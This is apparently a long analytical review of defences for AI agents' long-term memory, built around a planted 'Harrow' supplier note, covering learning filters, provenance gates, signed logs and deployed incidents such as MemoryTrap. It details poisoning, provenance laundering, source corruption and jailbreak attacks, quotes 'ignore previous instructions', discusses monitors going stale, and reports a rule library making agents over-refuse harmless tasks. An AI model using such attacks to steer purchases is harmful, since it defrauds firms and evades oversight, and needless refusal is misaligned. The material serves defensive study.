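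The researchers also checked whether the filter forgot how to handle ordinary prompts. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were unsafe. AdaptiveGuard stayed at about 85% throughout, but this is less impressive than it sounds because 640 of the 954 test prompts were unsafe. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the ones to find, as is usual, a filter that flagged every prompt would score 80.3%. When the researchers retrained all of GPT-2's parameters instead of the small added set, the filter caught every jailbreak but scored 80.0%, so it may have learned to flag nearly everything.

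False alarms on unusual but harmless prompts are a greater worry. Every Zulu prompt in the updates was an attack, and the tests included no harmless requests in Zulu. A filter that blocked all Zulu would have received a perfect score, even though Zulu-speaking customers would have been unable to use the product.

Nobody had to check the updates in this experiment because the researchers supplied only prompts they knew to be attacks. In use, the filter would have to rely on its own detector to find them. The paper's figures imply that the detector flags about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If 10 prompts in 10,000 were attacks, it would flag nearly all of them along with roughly 350 harmless ones. *AdaptiveGuard* describes no step for separating the two. If the filter learned to treat every flagged prompt as unsafe, about 97% of the prompts it learned from would be mislabelled.

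### Rules written from successful attacks

*Self-Evolving Defense* leaves the model's parameters alone and builds a library of written rules instead. For each task, the system works as follows:

1. It finds the three rules most relevant to the request, along with any more general rules above them, and adds them to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent does the task.
3. A judge model reads the full record of what happened and decides whether the agent did something harmful.
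4. If so, the system stores the record and writes up to three new rules, which describe the situation, the warning signs and the right response.
5. It merges the new rules with similar ones or groups them under a more general rule.

The library can change after any harmful task, but harmless tasks and refusals add nothing to it. In one series of coding tasks, the judge read 1,424 records, classified 96 as harmful and produced 23 rules.

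The main tests used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, that revised their prompts after seeing the defended agent's replies. On an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the library reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98% to 17.8% and X-Teaming's from 50% to 7.8%. Storing past attacks without turning them into rules reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate only to 42.3%. A fixed guard running on the same model reduced it only to 87.8%, so merely adding a second copy of the model to check for attacks does not explain the library's benefit.

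The learning defence had a smaller advantage on models that were harder to attack. On Kimi K3, the AutoDAN-Turbo attack succeeded 19.4% of the time with no defence, 12.2% with SafeHarbor, which uses a fixed library of safety rules, and 10.4% with the learning defence.

One experiment compared a frozen library of rules with one that kept learning. Both learned from the first 100 requests, then the researchers stopped one from adding rules while the X-Teaming attacks continued. Over all 320 HarmBench requests, the attacker succeeded 23.4% of the time (75 requests) with no defence, 13.4% (43) against the frozen library and 9.4% (30) against the learning one. Freezing the library after 100 requests kept about 70% of the benefit. The other 30% is a difference of 13 attacks in a single run. The frozen library had also already learned from 100 requests by the same attacker against the same agent,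 an advantage that a downloaded model would lack.

The attackers responded to the rules in force at the time, unlike the prewritten jailbreaks in the AdaptiveGuard experiment. The defence's learning also made their search longer. In a series of 100 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 against the undefended agent, after a median of 3 tries. Against the learning library it succeeded on 10, after a median of 11.5 tries. The first of those 10 successes came while the library was still empty. The attacker moved on to the next request after each success, and the paper does not report sending the winning prompts again once the library had rules against them. Its results therefore don't show how many old attacks survive an update, a number required for the exposure model.

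The judge was the same model as the agent, and no person approved the rules. An attack that fools both copies adds no rule, so the library may never cover the agent's worst blind spots. The judge can also be too strict. Some harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a test of agents' willingness to help with crimes, include steps that look suspicious, such as paying an investigator through a site on the Tor network. The judge called these harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar legitimate tasks. A frozen library learned from the harmful tasks slightly lowered the agent's score on the harmless ones, from 66.9% with no rules to 64.7%, and raised refusals from none to 5.1%. When the library kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell slightly further, to 63.1%, because of mistaken updates that no attacker had caused.

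### How attackers can shape a defence that learns

Attackers can influence a defence that keeps learning after installation, unlike a frozen one, because they supply some of its training material. This is easiest when the defence learns from blocked attempts, because then even a failed attack affects what it learns.

If the purchasing assistant's auditor learns from every note it blocks, an attacker could send dozens of crude injections that mention the firm's real packaging supplier. The auditor would correctly block them all, but it might also learn that notes mentioning this supplier are usually attacks. It could then block true notes about the supplier, which would leave the Harrow note without competition. The attacker could also flood the auditor with one kind of injection so that it learned little about any other. In the retraining experiment by He and colleagues, training on two templates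 made one unseen attack more successful, which suggests this could work.

Learning only from successful attacks, as *Self-Evolving Defense* does, makes this harder, because the attacker must first get the agent to do something that the judge considers harmful. But the model that writes the rules then reads a record of the attack, which contains the attacker's own words. If those words led it to add an exception for orders to Harrow, the system would put the exception in the agent's instructions, under a heading that marks the rules as mandatory.

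The rule library is in effect another persistent memory, so it needs an auditor too. *Self-Evolving Defense* notes that attackers can poison agents that learn from experience, but it reports no attempt to poison its own library. Its rules are at least readable. An employee could read 23 short rules in an afternoon and delete a strange one about Harrow, but nobody could do the same with the parameters that AdaptiveGuard changes.

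### From jailbreaks to a vendor's memory auditor

Neither learning defence is likely to learn anything from the Harrow note. AdaptiveGuard retrains on prompts that look unusual, and the note looks ordinary. *Self-Evolving Defense* updates only after the judge finds a harmful task. The record of the first session would show an assistant comparing prices and saving a useful fact, and the record from three weeks later would show an order to an approved supplier. Neither record looks harmful unless the judge can identify the real supplier. A vendor could address this by collecting reports from customers who had noticed odd orders, but its updates would then depend on how quickly customers notice and how reliable their reports are.

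Attackers also learn more slowly when they target memory. In these experiments, they could make thousands of attempts and saw each result immediately. Someone who plants a supplier note in memory may wait weeks to find out whether it worked, and may never know which check stopped it. That should make it much harder to find weaknesses in a hosted memory auditor than in the defences that Deep and colleagues broke. A downloaded auditor has less of this protection because attackers can test notes on their own copy. The tests by He and colleagues, by their own account, leave out attacks that persist in memory or return in later sessions.

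None of the experiments followed a vendor's schedule either. AdaptiveGuard can change after a single prompt and *Self-Evolving Defense* after a single task, while a vendor might collect attacks for a week, retrain, test the new version and release it. The results make it plausible that such updates would help, provided they cover varied attacks and someone checks for false alarms, but they do not show how often the vendor should release them.

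Testing the argument for updating would require running a frozen copy and an updated copy of the same memory auditor against the same adaptive attacker for months, which none of the four studies did. The copies would start out identical and run on the same kind of server, so that hosting could not explain any difference between them. The attacker would have the same budget against each copy and would keep searching for new attacks after every update. Researchers would measure success by what the agent did weeks later, and would count the true notes that each copy blocked. After each update, they would resend every attack that had worked before to see how many still did. They would need about 435 false notes for each copy to tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 5%.

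The attacker should also be allowed to send notes meant to mislead the updates, as a real attacker would. A third copy could change on the same schedule without learning from attacks, for example by switching between models of similar ability. If it did as well as the updated copy, the benefit would come from change itself, and a firm could get it by rotating models on its own hardware. If it did no better than the frozen copy, the firm would be paying for the vendor's knowledge of recent attacks, and updates from a vendor that learned of few attacks would be worth little.

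## Formal guarantees: ending the chain in code instead of in another model

A reader would find nothing wrong with the note "Approved supplier for packaging: Harrow", but the software that fetched the web page can record where the claim came from. A program could attach that origin to the note and prevent anything from a web page from determining whom the firm pays, without having to judge what the note means. The last checker would then be a short piece of code, the kind of checker for which the foundationalist's answer to the regress is most plausible.

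Security engineers call this information-flow control. Labels travel with data, and fixed rules decide what the data under each label may influence. Using an entry's origin only to adjust its ranking or to warn the agent works less well. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested origin as one factor in ranking search results. At the system's own settings, a trusted origin could offset a similarity deficit of at most 0.175, but false entries gained 0.32 just by being phrased like the question. A heavier penalty would also have buried true entries from untrusted sources, and the paper concludes that this kind of score has no usable setting. AAIF's *Your agents memory is a software supply chain* describes a test at the software company Arcade.dev in which telling an agent that stored text came from another agent cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

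### From the web page to the order

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, turns origin into a strict rule. The design works as follows:

1. When the agent stores an entry, a monitor outside the model labels it by the channel it came through: the user, an authenticated tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. The monitor ignores anything the text claims about itself.
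2. The label fixes what the entry may do. Entries from users and trusted tools can drive actions such as payments, and the agent's own notes can only inform it. Untrusted entries have no authority, although they can still appear in answers with their source shown.
3. Anything derived from an untrusted entry is also untrusted, including the agent's own summary of it and the output of any tool that received it as input.
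4. Before a consequential action, a gate picks out the value that matters, such as the payee, and checks whether an untrusted entry suggested it. If so, the gate requires either confirmation from two independent trusted sources or a user's approval of that exact action. Otherwise the action goes ahead.
5. The monitor adds each decision to a log that reveals later changes.

In the supplier case, the assistant's note inherits the web page's label. Three weeks later the assistant proposes an order to Harrow, and the gate finds that the name came from an untrusted entry. Neither the firm's supplier register nor its bank confirms Harrow, so the gate stops the order and asks an employee. An approval works once, for one payee and one amount, so an attacker cannot get approval for one supplier and then swap in another.

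The third step matters most, because agents rewrite what they read. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an instruction can survive a rewrite that removes both its hostile wording and its source. The paper's proposed firewall keeps the source with the entry and checks that source against the specific values in each tool call. Louck adds two other ways to launder a false entry. A trusted tool can repeat text an attacker gave it, or the attacker can plant several entries that appear to confirm one another. Under Louck's rules, the repeated text stays untrusted, and untrusted entries don't count as confirmation, however many there are.

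### What the model checker verified

Louck described a simplified version of the system in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems change from step to step, and ran a program that explores every state the description allows. This version had three memory slots, up to two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted entry caused a consequential action without the required confirmations or approval. When Louck turned off labelling at write time, or let the gate decide from an entry's content or recorded ancestry, the program found a sequence of steps that broke this rule.

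A real memory has far more than three slots. To go further, Louck had the program start from every state that satisfied the safety condition, including unreachable ones, and check that no single step could break the condition. Louck argued by hand that the result holds for any number of entries and sessions, and does not claim a machine-checked proof of this.

The result is also less surprising than "machine-checked" may suggest. In the model, the gate's condition for allowing an action is the safety condition itself, so any action that passes is safe by definition. The machine check also shows that no other step in the model, such as paraphrasing or confirming an entry, opens a way round the gate. The finding against content checks is limited too, because the model lets an attacker reword any entry without limit. This shows that such a check can fail but not how often. Leong's large judges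 caught a policy-style memo every time.

These guarantees all hold only if the labels are correct, as Louck states. *Conflux* (2026) proves a similar result about agents' permissions. It calls accurate provenance "the most contestable assumption" and says that results on finite models are not guarantees about deployed systems.

Louck then tested the design on eight language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Without a defence, direct attacks succeeded 84% of the time and laundered ones 68%. With the gate, neither kind succeeded, and the gate allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources confirmed. It also stopped four published memory attacks, which had worked in 38.2% of runs on undefended agents. Because the monitor had the right labels, the rule should block every attack, so the tests mainly confirm that the code follows it.

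The comparisons with other defences are weaker evidence, because Louck built stand-ins for those defences. The content-based stand-in let through 68% of laundered attacks, but its rule was to allow an action if any supporting entry looked benign. In a smaller test on three models, a real model judge let through 25.9% at a setting that blocked nothing legitimate.

The gate requires a user to confirm any action, even a harmless one, that only a web page supports. Removing the option of confirmation by trusted sources cut the share of tasks the agents completed from 96% to 77%. It is unknown how often a firm's routine orders have two independent sources behind them, and Louck leaves the question to future work.

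### Getting both confirmations

Requiring two confirmations helps only if one attack cannot produce both. Louck tested this on three models by letting the attacker take over trusted sources and use them to confirm a false value. One version of the monitor counted every source separately. The other recorded each source's domain, meaning who runs it and where its data come from, and counted all sources in the same domain as one.

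| Sources the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Attack success, counting sources | Attack success, tracking domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two independent | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two sharing a domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two independent | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The 67% is probably the share of tasks in which the agent tried to do what the attacker wanted. The same figure appears in more than half of the results for undefended agents, broken down by model and type of attack, so it probably doesn't mean that the gate stopped a third of attacks. If so, the gate doesn't stop an attacker who has enough confirmations.

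Suppose the firm's supplier register and its accounting system both load their data from one spreadsheet. If someone adds a row for Harrow, both systems confirm it, and a monitor that only counts confirmations counts two. This is a common-cause failure. Tracking domains prevents it, but only if somebody has recorded the shared spreadsheet in the monitor. Otherwise, the monitor assigns the two systems to separate domains and the 67% column applies again. Louck recognises hidden shared dependencies as the remaining risk and recommends that firms map them.

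Requiring a third confirmation stops an attacker who controls two sources, but any order with only two confirmations then goes to an employee. Louck suggests requiring two confirmations for routine, reversible actions and at least three for large payments.

The guarantee in the table's first row is weaker than it seems, because under Louck's published decision rule the gate requires confirmations only when an untrusted entry suggested the payee. An attacker who controls one source gains nothing by using it to confirm a planted note, but may get past the gate by using it to supply the name. If the attacker takes over the supplier register and Harrow's name comes from there, the name carries a trusted label and the order goes through without confirmation. A firm could close this gap by requiring two sources for every new payee, wherever the name came from, but this would cause more interruptions.

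### The same rules in a working agent

Every label in Louck's design comes from the harness, the software that runs between a model's calls, assembles its prompts and carries out its actions. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, review the controls available there and propose a record for each of eight points where information moves, such as reading a page, writing to memory or summarising a long session. They cite a study in which, in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, merging memories removed the limits on how a claim could be used. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that followed.

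Trust labels can spread too far as well as get lost. If a summary of a month's work takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

They also separate checks that need no model, such as comparing identifiers, from those that do. In 240 test runs, half with planted faults, the fixed checks caught 91.7% of the faults with no false alarms, typically in under a tenth of a millisecond each. A log of tool calls alone caught 16.7%. The fixed checks missed only constraints that a summary had dropped in paraphrase, and adding model checks raised the total to 98.3%. The planted faults were all of six kinds that the records were designed to expose, so the results are weak evidence of how well the checks would catch faults nobody anticipated.

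Shah and Kathrotia's trust model covers an attacker on a web page, but not a compromised harness, a compromised server running the AI model, or an operator who can rewrite the stored records, such as a dishonest administrator. When a firm rents its agent, the operator is the vendor, so the firm can't use the records to determine whether the vendor deserves trust.

The released version of OpenClaw, the agent that Dash and colleagues attacked, now has rules of this kind. Its *Memory architecture* labels each memory entry by origin: the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system's own instructions. Ordinary code writes the label to a database column that the model cannot change by writing text. A nightly process decides which notes to promote to the core memory that loads at the start of a session, and drops untrusted candidates before any model reads them.

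Under these rules, the Harrow note would stay out of core memory but remain in the daily notes. When an employee asked for boxes, the assistant could still find the note by searching, wrapped in a notice that it is untrusted. Whether the assistant then placed the order would depend on how the model responded to the notice, and two of the agents in Leong's tests ignored a similar label every time. OpenClaw's gate controls promotion to core memory but, unlike Louck's, does not check the payee when the agent places an order.

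The documentation is frank about other gaps:

- After a tool returns something from the internet, everything the assistant writes in that turn counts as untrusted. This works only for tools that declare their results as coming from the network. If the assistant saves a web page to a file and later reads the file, its notes count as its own.
- Anyone or anything that can edit the memory files is inside the boundary of trust, and handwritten entries remain eligible for promotion. OpenClaw's *Provenance* confirms that the rules do not stop a tool with file access from writing there directly.

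There may be another gap, because the untrusted mark clears when the user sends the next message, even though the page's text can still be in the conversation. If the employee replied "thanks, save that", the note might count as the assistant's own.

### Why an intact record can be false

When prevention fails, the firm has to work out what happened from its records. A tamper-evident log makes those records hard to change unnoticed. Each record includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous record, so altering an old record breaks the match with the one after it. Someone who controls the entire log could recompute every later hash, so operators periodically deposit the latest one with an outside party.

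None of this helps with an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that if the harness leaves out a forbidden action, the remaining records and their fingerprints are the same as if the action had never happened, so no check of them can tell the two cases apart. The paper cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in the log a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

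A record can also be false from the start. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for signing records of what agents do, acknowledges that anyone with the signing key can produce a valid record of something that did not occur. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for signed messages between agents, adds that signatures cannot establish that something did not happen, that a fact is still current, or that the agent meant well. The damage from a stolen key depends on what the key is used for. In *CONTINUITY* (2026), a thief with the memory component's key can forge only that component's output, but a thief with the key that issues permissions can grant any permission, and the guarantee is lost unless someone revokes the key.

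*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign the receipt, since a compromised agent can falsify its own account. If the assistant pays Harrow, the bank's signed receipt would show the payment whatever the assistant's log contained. A receipt from Harrow would be less useful as evidence, because a dishonest supplier could refuse to issue one.

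Ordinary logs fall well short of these designs. OpenClaw's *Audit history* warns users that "Absence of a row proves nothing", because a crash or a full queue can lose records. The log omits message text and tool arguments, so it would show that the assistant used a purchasing tool but not that it chose Harrow. It also returns nothing older than 30 days. If the assistant placed the order three weeks after saving the note, and someone questioned the order two weeks later, the record of the first session would be gone.

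Someone or something also has to read the log. Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, assigns this to a group of small models and rule-based checkers that watch signed receipts. In 150 test episodes, the full system took 11.9 seconds on average to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for simple log monitoring. Gupta argues that a varied group reduces shared blind spots but does not measure how often its members are wrong at the same time. The signed log gives these auditors better evidence, but it does not settle who checks them.

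### What the firm still has to trust

The gate's code can be short enough for an outsider to read in full, and an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing a note. It is therefore reasonable to say that this one component can't be wrong, deceived or compromised in the way a model can. But the gate still depends on correct labels, a complete map of which sources share data, uncompromised keys, and administrators who do not rewrite the code or the records. Any of these can fail, so the firm is still tolerating some error. However, a well-chosen sentence in a note is no longer enough for an attack to succeed. An attacker now has to steal a key, exploit a wrong label, win an employee's approval or corrupt trusted sources. Confirming a planted name takes two corrupted sources, but one is enough if it supplies the name itself.

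One of the assumptions is about the person who clicks "approve". *PerMIT* (2026), another memory design with machine-checked theorems, assumes that a user who accepts a page of entries intends each one, and that a user who accepts a summary has checked it against its sources. A busy employee with twelve pending entries may do neither. Louck's design depends on such approvals whenever an entry lacks two trusted sources, so an employee who approves Harrow because the assistant recommended it defeats the gate even though the code runs correctly.

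Some memory tasks are beyond rules about origin altogether:

- The rules do not establish whether an entry is true. Shah and Kathrotia list the truth of a memory entry as an open problem except where a test can settle it, as with code that either runs or does not.
- Some requests have no trusted answer to compare with. If an employee asks the assistant to find a new box supplier, the name has to come from outside. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) studies choices of this kind and points out that a publisher's misleading claim about its own product has a perfectly correct origin. The same holds when an attacker corrupts an authoritative source directly.
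- Entries that influence advice without triggering an action pass freely. Louck reports that false memories still biased answers under every defence tested, including the new one.
- Semantic drift needs no untrusted source. When repeated summarising distorts the firm's own records, every step has a trusted origin.

These tasks still need a model or a person who can assess meaning. The rules work best for protecting specific, checkable values, such as payees, addresses and permissions, in consequential actions.

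### Whether fixed code can stay frozen

In the exposure model, a frozen auditor does badly because attackers eventually find a wording that gets past it. Rewording doesn't help against a gate that ignores wording, so an attacker would have to find a mislabelled channel or a trusted source to corrupt. There is no reason to expect a year of trying new phrases to help with either, so the usual argument against frozen defences is much weaker against such a gate.

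But the code has to match the agent around it, and agents change. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* acknowledged that text the assistant derived from a web page inherited the trust level of whoever had sent the message, so a note taken from a stranger's page in the owner's session would have counted as trustworthy. The developers later added the rule that marks the rest of the turn as untrusted. A firm that had frozen the earlier version would still have the hole, and an attacker could use it without a new phrase. Somebody also has to decide whether each new tool's output is trusted, so rule sets go out of date even when their logic is sound.

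*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of HACL*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux that Bhargavan helps maintain. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified source code, which a tool translates into C and assembly. They twice found errors in the specifications, which meant the code had been proved to do the wrong thing. More often, users found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. Bhargavan calls proofs "living artifacts" because a change to the code can void them, and his team reruns them before accepting any change.

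OpenClaw doesn't yet link its formal models to its code. Its *Formal verification (security models)* lists machine-checked claims about permissions and the separation of users, but none about memory. It also warns that the models may drift from the program. A later version, *Formal verification*, adds that the public repository with the models was unreachable and that no automatic check tied the models to the code.

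Where the proof is available, an update to a gate is easier to trust than an update to a model. The firm, or a consultant it hires, can read the changed lines and rerun the proof instead of planting thousands of false notes to estimate a new miss rate. It can also leave the gate's code unchanged until the agent changes, without having to keep up with a weekly release. But someone has to revise the lists the gate reads whenever the assistant gets a new tool or the supplier register starts drawing on a new source.

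## What deployed systems show about auditors, updates and local copies

In a few documented cases, an auditor, an update or a hosted model in a deployed product failed or needed repair. Each case can show that a kind of failure happens, and sometimes why, but not how often.

### A memory auditor that set off a scanner

OpenClaw's users can extend the agent with add-ons from the ClawHub marketplace. One add-on, *Memory Poison Auditor*, searches the agent's memory files for planted text. According to its listing, it looks for injected instructions, rules such as "always recommend X", unusual repetition of a brand name and false claims of approval. It relies mainly on text patterns and a count of brand names, but users can also have it send doubtful passages to an outside language model for a second opinion.

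ClawHub publishes results from several scanners for each add-on, and the results for this one conflicted. On 30 April 2026, a ClawHub check that reads code without running it found nothing suspicious. On 10 May, ClawHub's main scanner, ClawScan, held the add-on for human review because its files contained signs of the phrase "ignore previous instructions". The next day, ClawHub showed a pass from VirusTotal, a service that pools many antivirus products. By mid-June, ClawHub listed eight findings from NVIDIA's SkillSpector, one critical, alongside a VirusTotal result in which all 62 products rated the add-on clean.

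ClawScan had almost certainly matched the auditor's own search patterns, since a program that searches for a phrase usually has to contain it. ClawScan also uses a language model, which judged the add-on benign, but the pattern match still required a human review. For another memory auditor on the marketplace, ClawHub's *Memory Audit Guardian* (2026) names the model as gpt-5-mini. Here, a set of patterns checked the memory files, a scanner made of more patterns and a small model checked the auditor, and the final check went to a person.

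The scanners also found problems unrelated to the phrase. When the user turns on AI review, the add-on can send up to 10,000 characters of a memory entry to an outside provider. A firm that chose a local auditor to keep its supplier records in-house would then be sending some of them out. The add-on also saves up to 400 characters of each entry in its reports. If it flagged the note about Harrow Packaging, the report would contain the note, and an agent that later read the report might mistake the note for a trusted record.

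SkillSpector rated the transfer to an outside provider as critical and flagged that the code shows users no warning. VirusTotal accepted the same transfer because users must first supply a key for the provider's service. The dispute is about what counts as consent, which somebody at the firm has to decide because another scanner would not settle it.

None of these scanners measured how many false notes the auditor catches. ClawScan does not run the add-ons it examines, so a pass means only that the files look harmless. Even that is uncertain, because between February and May 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious add-ons that the marketplace had not blocked.

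### Two tokens that were slightly too long

OWASP's *Agent Memory Guard* is a free program that checks everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory. It detects changes to fixed values by comparing fingerprints, and it searches for injected commands, leaked secrets, attempts to change protected fields and entries of unusual size. The user's policy file determines whether the program allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks what it finds. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that, in the project's tests, the program caught 37 of 40 attacks and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless entries. A check typically took 59 millionths of a second.

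Two of the three misses were access tokens, strings that let a program log in to a service. The guard's pattern for one kind of GitHub token requires exactly 36 characters after the opening letters, and the test token had 37. Its pattern for a Google key requires 35, and the test key had 38. Vaishnavi Gudur, who leads the project, chose exact lengths to avoid flagging random strings, but the patterns go out of date when a provider lengthens its tokens. The third miss was an entry of 58,913 bytes, below the guard's limit of 64 kilobytes. In use, a second check for sudden growth in an entry might have caught it, but each test started with an empty history.

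This illustrates well how a fixed rule can fail without anyone attacking it, but it is weaker evidence that the rules had already gone out of date. The project wrote the 40 attacks by hand, and Gudur says the team checked its patterns against the providers' documentation, so the test tokens may have had lengths that no provider had issued. The 15 harmless entries are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, because an auditor that wrongly flagged one harmless entry in ten would still have about a 21% chance of flagging none of them.

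The repair is easy to inspect because it only requires changing one number in one pattern. A customer can read the change and see that a looser pattern will also flag more harmless strings. Gudur planned looser patterns for version 0.3.0. The guard runs on the user's own system, so a firm that never installed a newer version would keep the old patterns. The download page for version 0.2.2 uses a signed entry in a public log to link the file to the source code and automated build that produced it. This helps a firm detect a file swapped on its way from the project, but not a mistake in the rules.

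Attackers can read these rules too. Gudur argues that knowing the rules does not let them bypass the protected fields or the fingerprints, but admits that they could encode a secret so that the patterns don't match it. The project planned to let teams add private detectors, and to test the guard with attacks written by people who know its rules.

The Harrow note would pass, because it contains no command or secret and is not unusually long. But if the firm kept its list of approved suppliers in a protected field, the guard could stop the assistant from adding Harrow to that list, no matter how the web page phrased its claim. The note could still be among the assistant's ordinary notes, so the assistant would also need an instruction to order only from the list.

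### Closing one route into Claude Code's memory

Cisco researchers found a flaw in Claude Code and named it MemoryTrap. When a user asks the agent to set up a downloaded project, it offers to install the software packages the project needs. If the user agrees, a script in one of them overwrites the memory files of every project on the machine. The script also changes a settings file so that the attacker's text reaches the model with every prompt, and it turns automatic memory back on in case the user had switched it off. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into its system prompt, where the model treated them as high-authority instructions. In Cisco's demonstration, the poisoned agent advised the user to store a secret key in shared source code and gave no warning.

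Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, published on 20 February 2026, according to *Claude Code v2.1.50* (2026). Cisco's account does not include the date of its report to Anthropic, so how long the fix took is not public. The same release contained about 26 changes and came roughly 24 hours after the previous one. Few customers could examine updates at that pace, so most of those who got the fix had to trust Anthropic about the other changes.

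MemoryTrap is the clearest case here of an update that helped. The new version removed a dangerous weakness that anyone who had frozen an earlier version would still have. But the fix came from outside research, so it doesn't show a vendor learning from attacks on its customers, which is the main advantage claimed for a hosted defence. Cisco demonstrated the attack itself, so it's also unclear from this case whether the update arrived before any real attacker used the weakness. No memory auditor was involved, since the fault lay in how much authority the agent gave its memory.

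The fix was also narrow. Idan Habler, one of the researchers who found the flaw, called it "the right fix for the path we found" in an article for OWASP, and asked how many other agents still trust their memory by default. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine and any scripts running under it, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. A malicious script can therefore still write to the memory files, although its text now has less authority. That may not be much protection, since Opus 4.7, a model newer than the fix, usually followed the outdated-package rule that Gadgil and colleagues planted in Claude Code's memory files.

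The update also did not clean memory that was already poisoned. Juan Carlos Munera's *When the AI Forgets What It Knows* warns that files written before the fix may still contain an attacker's instructions and advises teams to review them by hand. Habler, interviewed in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, recommends giving stored memories an expiry date, which would eventually remove poisoned entries that nobody had noticed. Memories would have to expire within three weeks to stop the Harrow order, and true notes about suppliers would expire just as fast.

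### A monitor tuned to the previous model

An auditor can also go out of date because the agent it watches has changed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen inside an AI company whose own agents write much of its code. When the company upgrades the model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitor's settings still suit the old model. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, the monitor keeps grading the new model against the old one until somebody revises the rules.

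Carlucci and colleagues identified this failure in a model of a generic company, which they built from public documents and examined for weaknesses using methods from aviation and nuclear safety. They had no operating data and did not confirm that any of the weaknesses occurs in practice. They also used a language model to suggest candidate weaknesses, so their critique of AI oversight relies partly on AI. Their method for finding the outdated monitor assumes that people and systems work as well as they can, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitor.

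Leong's experiments make the scenario more believable, because GPT-5.1 followed the planted email rule far more often than GPT-5 had. A subtler change could also matter. Suppose the purchasing assistant used to write "according to a supplier's website" in its notes, and the firm's auditor came to depend on that phrase. If the new model writes shorter notes without it, the auditor may begin to pass notes it used to catch, even though neither the attack nor the auditor's code has changed.

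Late review adds to the risk. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI uses a model to review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and gets the results about 30 minutes later, while people at Anthropic read roughly 30 summaries a week. A warning may therefore arrive after the company has accepted the code. A 30-minute delay would hardly matter for the Harrow note, which does nothing for three weeks, but it would matter for a payment the assistant makes at once.

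Carlucci and colleagues also describe a common-cause failure that begins with people. In their model, the same policies govern the agent's instructions, the review of its code and the monitor's alert thresholds. Staff who are tired of false alarms may delete rules that have never caught anything, grant more exceptions and leave review requirements unchanged as the workload grows. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken every check at about the same time. A firm that ran three memory auditors under one policy could lose much of the benefit of having three.

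The agent's own work can also become the standard for judging it. In the modelled company, the agent reads the existing code before each task, and reviewers use that code to decide what looks normal. As the agent writes more of the code, its habits look more normal. The same can happen with a memory auditor that compares each entry with its neighbours, because the assistant wrote most of the neighbours.

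The remedy Carlucci and colleagues derive is to detect when a model has outgrown its safeguards, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. The firm could do this by planting its 100 false notes again whenever the vendor changes the assistant's model, and requiring an employee to approve orders until the auditor passes. Freezing the auditor makes sense only if the firm can also freeze the assistant or is willing to retest the two together.

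### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It complied by switching both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under its export-control powers, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the department sent it. According to Silicon Sands News, an industry newsletter, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The newsletter reports that the controls were lifted on 30 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

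The reasons for the order are known mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in disputing them. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It also said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The government was acting as an auditor of the vendor, and Anthropic objected that nobody could check the government's evidence.

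No public report describes a memory auditor that stopped working because of the order, but the case shows that a firm can lose a hosted model within hours for reasons unrelated to how it used the model. Leong set the small judges to let a document through if the reply came too late. If a firm's auditor had run on Fable 5 with that setting, its assistant would have saved unchecked notes for 18 days, and these would have stayed in memory after the auditor came back. With the opposite setting, the assistant could have saved nothing in that time.

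Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the firm could have switched its auditor to one of them. That would have kept the checks running, but with a model whose miss rate the firm had probably never measured. Silicon Sands News advises companies to practise such a switch and record how many days it takes.

In the exposure model, updating still helps despite an outage of this length. If attackers need 10 days on average, and an auditor with weekly updates is missing for 18 days a year while the assistant keeps saving notes, its exposure rises from 28% to about 32%, still far below that of a frozen auditor. But the model treats all exposed days alike, and attackers who read about the shutdown would have known that they did not need to search for a clever wording.

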